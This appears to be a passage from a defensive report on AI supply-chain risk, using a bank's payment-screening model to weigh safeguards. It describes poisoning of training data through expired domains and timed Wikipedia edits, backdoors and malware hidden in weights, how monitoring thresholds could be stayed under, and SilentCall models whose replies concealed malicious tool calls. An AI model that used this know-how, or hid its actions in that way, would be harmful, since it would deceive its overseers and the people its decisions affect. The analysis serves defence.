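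The survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, so those percentages represent 14 and five people. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure for limited visibility could plausibly be anywhere between 52% and 94%. These respondents were not randomly sampled, and answered the questions before a workshop on AI supply chains. Their employers included Microsoft, which sells AI services, and the Oxford centre that co-wrote the paper. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, a British public-private programme, supported the work. Security specialists may see more of their supply chains than most buyers do, or they may be more willing to admit what they can't see.

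*The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) surveyed a much larger sample of 3,001 information security workers, two-thirds in the UK and the rest in the US. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, commissioned the survey. Of the respondents, 41% named managing third-party risk as a current challenge. Some 95% were investing in AI governance, but only 21% listed setting or enforcing rules for responsible AI use among their priorities for the coming year. None of these figures shows how many buyers examine a supplier's model before using it.

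### Where the official figures on leaks and poisoning come from

Governments have repeated survey figures of this kind. The first edition of the joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), reported that around 65% of organisations had suffered an AI-related data leak, 13% had reported breaches of their AI systems, and around 25% had been victims of data poisoning. The March 2026 edition, also published as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, replaced the first figure with "the majority" and the other two with "several". The list of changes in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) does not include these replacements. Neither edition names the surveys.

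The closest match for the agencies' 65% leak figure is a survey of more than 400 American and British security leaders by Metomic, a company that sells tools for preventing data loss. Digitalisation World's *AI data leaks impact 68% of organisations* puts the survey's figure at 68%, so the agencies may have used another source. Sutherland (2025), in *68% of Organizations Experienced Data Leakage From Employee AI Usage*, attributes these leaks to employees sharing sensitive information with AI tools. An analyst who pastes customer records into a chatbot causes such a leak even if every supplier is sound, so the survey provides little evidence about compromised suppliers.

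The poisoning figure probably comes from Muncaster's survey, in which 26% of respondents reported AI data poisoning in the previous 12 months. There is good reason to doubt it, because 71% in the same survey reported that their organisation had been fined over data protection in the past year. That is more than 2,100 respondents, and regulators in the two countries announce far fewer fines than that. People can also report only the poisoning they notice, and the detection experiments suggest that poisoning is too hard to detect for a quarter of organisations to have identified it reliably. Some respondents may have counted any bad data as poisoned.

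The guidance also claims that "joint reporting" has confirmed that attackers are already poisoning training data. It links to *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies. Four of the six also wrote or endorsed the guidance, so this is not independent confirmation. *AI Data Security* states that malicious actors use data poisoning but describes no actual case. Its most detailed evidence is a 2023 study of what attackers could do. The agencies may know of cases they cannot publish, but outsiders cannot assess them. The Pravda articles in Common Crawl are better documented, although DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from them.

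### What a hash can catch

The 2023 study is more useful for judging safeguards than how often attacks happen. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages or images separately. If a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different material at the same address. NSA and its partners report that buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively would often cost about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one collection of images.

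A hash prevents this if the dataset's curator recorded one for each item when compiling the list. Developers can then discard any item whose hash no longer matches.

Checking a hash would not prevent the study's other attack. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before the copy and get it into the dataset before a volunteer corrects it. The study estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The hash would match for every developer who downloaded that copy, because the bad edit was already in the official version. The agencies recommend copying pages in random order, or holding back new edits until someone has reviewed them.

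The NSA and its partners also suggest adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues cast doubt on this, since 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model no matter how much clean text it was trained on.

### Why a signature does not prove honest training

Cesarano and Monperrus group the weaknesses of current safeguards into four gaps:

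- *Verifiability*: a matching hash does not show that a model came from the training procedure its records describe.
- *Versioning*: no tool keeps track of which parts depend on one another's behaviour, and the provider of a hosted model can change it without the customer's agreement.
- *Observability*: an AI system can get worse without crashing, and ordinary monitoring does not identify the cause.
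- *Traceability*: a model can have several parents, made by different organisations through steps that nobody can repeat exactly, and existing formats for provenance records cannot represent this.

The verifiability gap explains the main limit of signatures. A model's weights W are the result of a training process T:

W = T(D, C, R, M),

where D is the data, C the training code, R the random numbers and M the way the machines round and order their arithmetic. The publisher signs a hash of W. When the bank checks the signature, it learns that the file hasn't changed since the signing and that the signer held the publisher's key. The check doesn't involve D, C, R or M.

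An outsider can rarely close this gap by retraining a large model, because differences in M usually prevent an exact match. The publisher can sign a statement of which data and code it used. The signature makes it harder for the publisher to deny the claim later, but the bank still has to trust that the claim is true.

Signatures can also cover training data. NSA and its partners recommend that everyone who changes a training dataset sign the change, and that developers record the changes in a log whose entries can't be changed or deleted. A dishonest labeller who marks frauds as legitimate would still produce valid signatures. But if the bank's vendor later learned that this labeller had taken bribes, it could find and remove every record the labeller had handled, then retrain the model.

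Safe file formats address a different danger. They are meant to prevent a model's file from running code when someone opens it. The agencies see few disadvantages in these formats and recommend them wherever possible. The formats still depend on the loading software, in which Digregorio and colleagues found flaws. They also do not protect against a backdoor, because it is in the model's weights.

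Attackers can also hide pieces of malware in a model's weights for another program to extract and run. The agencies say that compressing or fine-tuning the model can break up this malware, but often makes the model perform worse. Either step also changes the file, so the publisher's signature no longer matches and the vendor has to sign the new version itself.

### Lists of parts and promises about data

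An AI bill of materials is most useful after something has gone wrong. When attackers corrupted LiteLLM in March, a company with a complete inventory could have found the package in minutes, even if an agent framework had installed it.

NCSC-NZ and its partners advise organisations to require these inventories from suppliers, and Plexal and GCSCC recommend them as a defence against backdoors and poisoned models. But an inventory lists parts by name, so it doesn't distinguish a poisoned dataset from a clean one with the same name. A buyer also can't easily check that the list is complete. Engineers can scan a computer for installed packages and compare the results with the list, but they can't extract a list of training datasets from a model's weights. Some tests can indicate whether a particular record was in the training data, but the buyer must already have that record.

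The bank's model is also hard to trace. It was built from a base model, the broker's records and the bank's own payments, and the base model may itself be a merger of several others. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto, another scheme for build records, cannot represent this kind of history. A simple list of the model's ancestors would still help the bank by showing whether two vendors started from the same base model.

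NSA and its partners would go further and have suppliers formally certify that their data and models are free from *known* compromised data. "Known" weakens this considerably, because a supplier that has never looked for poisoning can sign honestly. The certificate would be more useful if it listed the supplier's checks and their results.

### Fixed versions, and the GPT-4 case

Many buyers could prevent the simplest supply-chain attacks by specifying an exact version of each component and changing it only after a test. LiteLLM's pipeline would not have fetched the corrupted Trivy scanner if its developers had done this. The agencies recommend the same for models, along with a register of the versions an organisation has checked and approved. A fixed version does not protect the buyer if it was already malicious when approved, and a buyer who never updates misses security fixes.

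In an AI system, the buyer has to fix the versions of several parts together. Besides the search index and the model that built it, Cesarano and Monperrus list a prompt and the output format that other software expects, and a fine-tuned add-on and its base model. Outside data are harder to fix because a source can change its content or cleaning methods without announcing a new version. The bank can't freeze its sanctions list, because it would then release payments to people the government added later. It can instead save a dated copy of the list each day and examine every removal.

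Customers of a hosted model may not be able to stay on one version. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June versions of the model. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou ran the test. In the first edition of their paper, the test used only prime numbers, and GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

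Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected that a model could score highly on such a test by always answering "prime". They argued that GPT-4 had changed its usual guess rather than lost an ability. Chen and his co-authors then added an equal number of non-primes, which produced the figures of 84% and 51%. Guessing would score about 51% on a balanced test. The results are therefore good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but weak evidence that it became less capable in general.

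The change in behaviour was enough to cause trouble for a customer whose software depended on the old answers. Developers could still request the March version by specifying its date, but only for a limited time that OpenAI chose. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore go too far when they write that users could not go back to an earlier version.

### Tests, monitoring and second opinions

A buyer that can't prevent a change can try to detect it. The agencies recommend quarantining outside data until someone has tested it, and testing models on arrival and at intervals afterwards. For the bank, this could mean replaying 10,000 past payments through each new release and comparing every decision with the previous version's. The replay will almost certainly reveal a change that affects one payment in 1,000, because about ten of the replayed payments should be affected, but it has a 90% chance of missing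 a change that affects one in 100,000. Scanning for backdoors can help detect such rare behaviour, but only within the limits found in the detection experiments.

The results also depend on the reference payments. NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that a comparison is invalid if someone has corrupted the data used for it. The bank should choose its own payments and not share them with the vendor, who could otherwise train a model to treat exactly those payments correctly.

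Monitoring extends testing into the period when the system is in use. According to a rule of thumb from NSA and its partners, gradual changes in a system's accuracy usually mean that the world has changed since training, while abrupt changes are more likely to mean an attack. This rule may catch an attacker who wants to disrupt the system, but it would not expose one who wants a few payments released.

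Suppose the bank screens 100,000 payments a day and normally holds 2% of them, or 2,000. Chance alone would make the daily number vary, with a standard deviation of

√(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 44.

If the bank investigates only when the number differs from normal by three standard deviations, an attacker could release up to 130 extra payments a day without reliably setting off the alarm. Real payments also vary with weekends and paydays, so the true threshold would be higher, and one fraudulent payment a day would not be noticed.

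Even a genuine alarm does not close the observability gap, because the bank would know that decisions had changed but not whether the model, the prompt, the search index or the customers had caused the change. To find out, it needs to record the input, the answer and the version of every part in use for each decision. It could then rerun the same payment, changing one part at a time.

The agencies also recommend models that output their reasoning, which they expect will make problems such as poisoning easier to identify. That output may omit malicious behavior, since in SilentCall the models' replies to the user never mentioned their malicious tool calls.

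Comparing models can reveal problems that one model's record cannot. If the vendor trained one model with the broker's data and another without it, the payments they disagreed on would be a good place to look for poisoning. The agencies consider such comparisons too costly for low-risk uses. The simulations of majority voting also showed that agreement is weak evidence when the models are built on the same base model.

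The bank's old rule-based program contains no trained weights, so it can serve as an independent check on the new model. The bank could run it in the background and send an analyst the payments that only the new model would release. The bank presumably replaced the old program because it was worse, so this would produce many false alarms. The extra work might still be acceptable for payments above £100,000.

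### Limits on what the system may do

Limits on the system's authority work even if nobody detects the compromise, unlike most of these safeguards. The agencies recommend giving software the minimum permissions it needs, and Plexal and GCSCC list connections with excessive permissions among the ways attackers could alter a model's behaviour. The tokens behind the Amazon Q attack and LiteLLM's second compromise had more access than they needed.

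At the bank, ordinary program code could stop the model from releasing any transfer above £10,000, or more than £20,000 a day to any account that the bank's customers had never paid before. Even with a perfect backdoor that the bank never discovered, a thief could then steal at most £20,000 a day through each new account, and would need 50 such accounts to steal £1 million in one day.

The guarantee holds only if the limit is enforced outside the model. An instruction in the prompt not to release more than £10,000 doesn't provide it, because the model could fail to follow it. The code that enforces the limit also depends on suppliers, but it can be short enough for the bank's engineers to write and check themselves. Limits delay some honest customers, and patient thieves can stay below them.

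### Contracts, and who answers for a wrong decision

A contract can give the bank some of the information and access that the other safeguards need, but it can't establish that a model is sound. The agencies suggest that contracts require suppliers to report incidents, give the buyer the right to audit, limit how the supplier uses the buyer's data, and state who is responsible for what. For an AI model, the bank should also require advance notice of changes, a period in which it can return to the previous version, and the name of the base model.

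The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) advises organisations to "Know Your Supplier", echoing banks' duty to know their customers. The bank may be able to do this with its vendor, but it has no contract with the volunteers who maintain the libraries the vendor uses. Even a supplier under contract cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed.

Legislation covers some suppliers that contracts miss. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and give information to companies that build products on them, with exemptions for many open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also protect them against cyberattacks.

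The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems will have to guard against data and model poisoning where appropriate. They will also need written agreements with their component suppliers, except for most free and open-source components. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

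These rules would cover a model that decides on loans if a bank used it in the EU. They probably would not cover payment screening, because the Act's entry for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, is more relevant to an EU bank. It requires financial firms to manage the risks from their technology suppliers and keeps them fully responsible for their legal obligations when they use an outside service.

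So if the model wrongly releases a payment, the regulator will hold the bank accountable, not the vendor. The bank can try to recover its loss from the vendor, and the vendor from its own suppliers. But a claim against the base model's publisher is likely to fail if it released the model free under a licence that disclaims liability. The bank would also have to prove that the vendor's model caused the loss, which the observability and traceability gaps make difficult. Plexal and GCSCC find that providers and users of AI systems currently share little of the risk, and suggest that insurance and regulation may have to define who is accountable.

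### The safeguards at the bank

The best safeguard for the bank depends on which supplier someone has compromised:

| What has happened | Most useful safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the base model's file on the hub | Signature, or a hash recorded earlier | The intruder has the publisher's signing key |
| A software library releases a malicious version | Exact versions, tested before approval | The approved version was already malicious |
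| The vendor changes a prompt or model without notice | Replay of past payments | The change affects only rare payments |
| The data broker supplies mislabelled records | Comparison with a model trained without them | The two models differ only on a trigger that the comparison lacks |
| Someone removes a name from the vendor's sanctions list | Daily comparison with the government's list | The search fails to match a name that is on the list |
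| The base model has a well-hidden backdoor | Limits on payments, and independent decisions on the largest | Thefts that stay within the limits |

The bank could start with the cheapest safeguards: exact versions, recorded hashes and the daily check of the sanctions list. Limits on payments should come next, because they also protect against backdoors that nobody can find. A second model costs more, and the bank should buy one only after learning which base model each vendor uses.

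The bank may learn that, for six weeks, an outsider could upload files in the name of the base model's publisher. If it has the date and hash of the vendor's download, it can find out the same day whether the file was downloaded during that period and whether it matches a copy that the publisher confirms is clean. If it matches, the bank can rule out that intrusion as a cause of wrong decisions. Without those records, it has to treat the file as suspect.

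Suppose the file doesn't match, and the bank has already used the suspect model for 90 days to screen nine million payments. If it kept a record of each decision, it can run all nine million through the old rule-based program and a model built on a different base, and have analysts recheck the largest 0.1% by hand. At ten minutes each, those 9,000 payments would take 1,500 hours, or about four weeks' work for ten analysts. Most of the money from any fraudulent payments would be gone by then, but the bank would know more about which past decisions it could still rely on.
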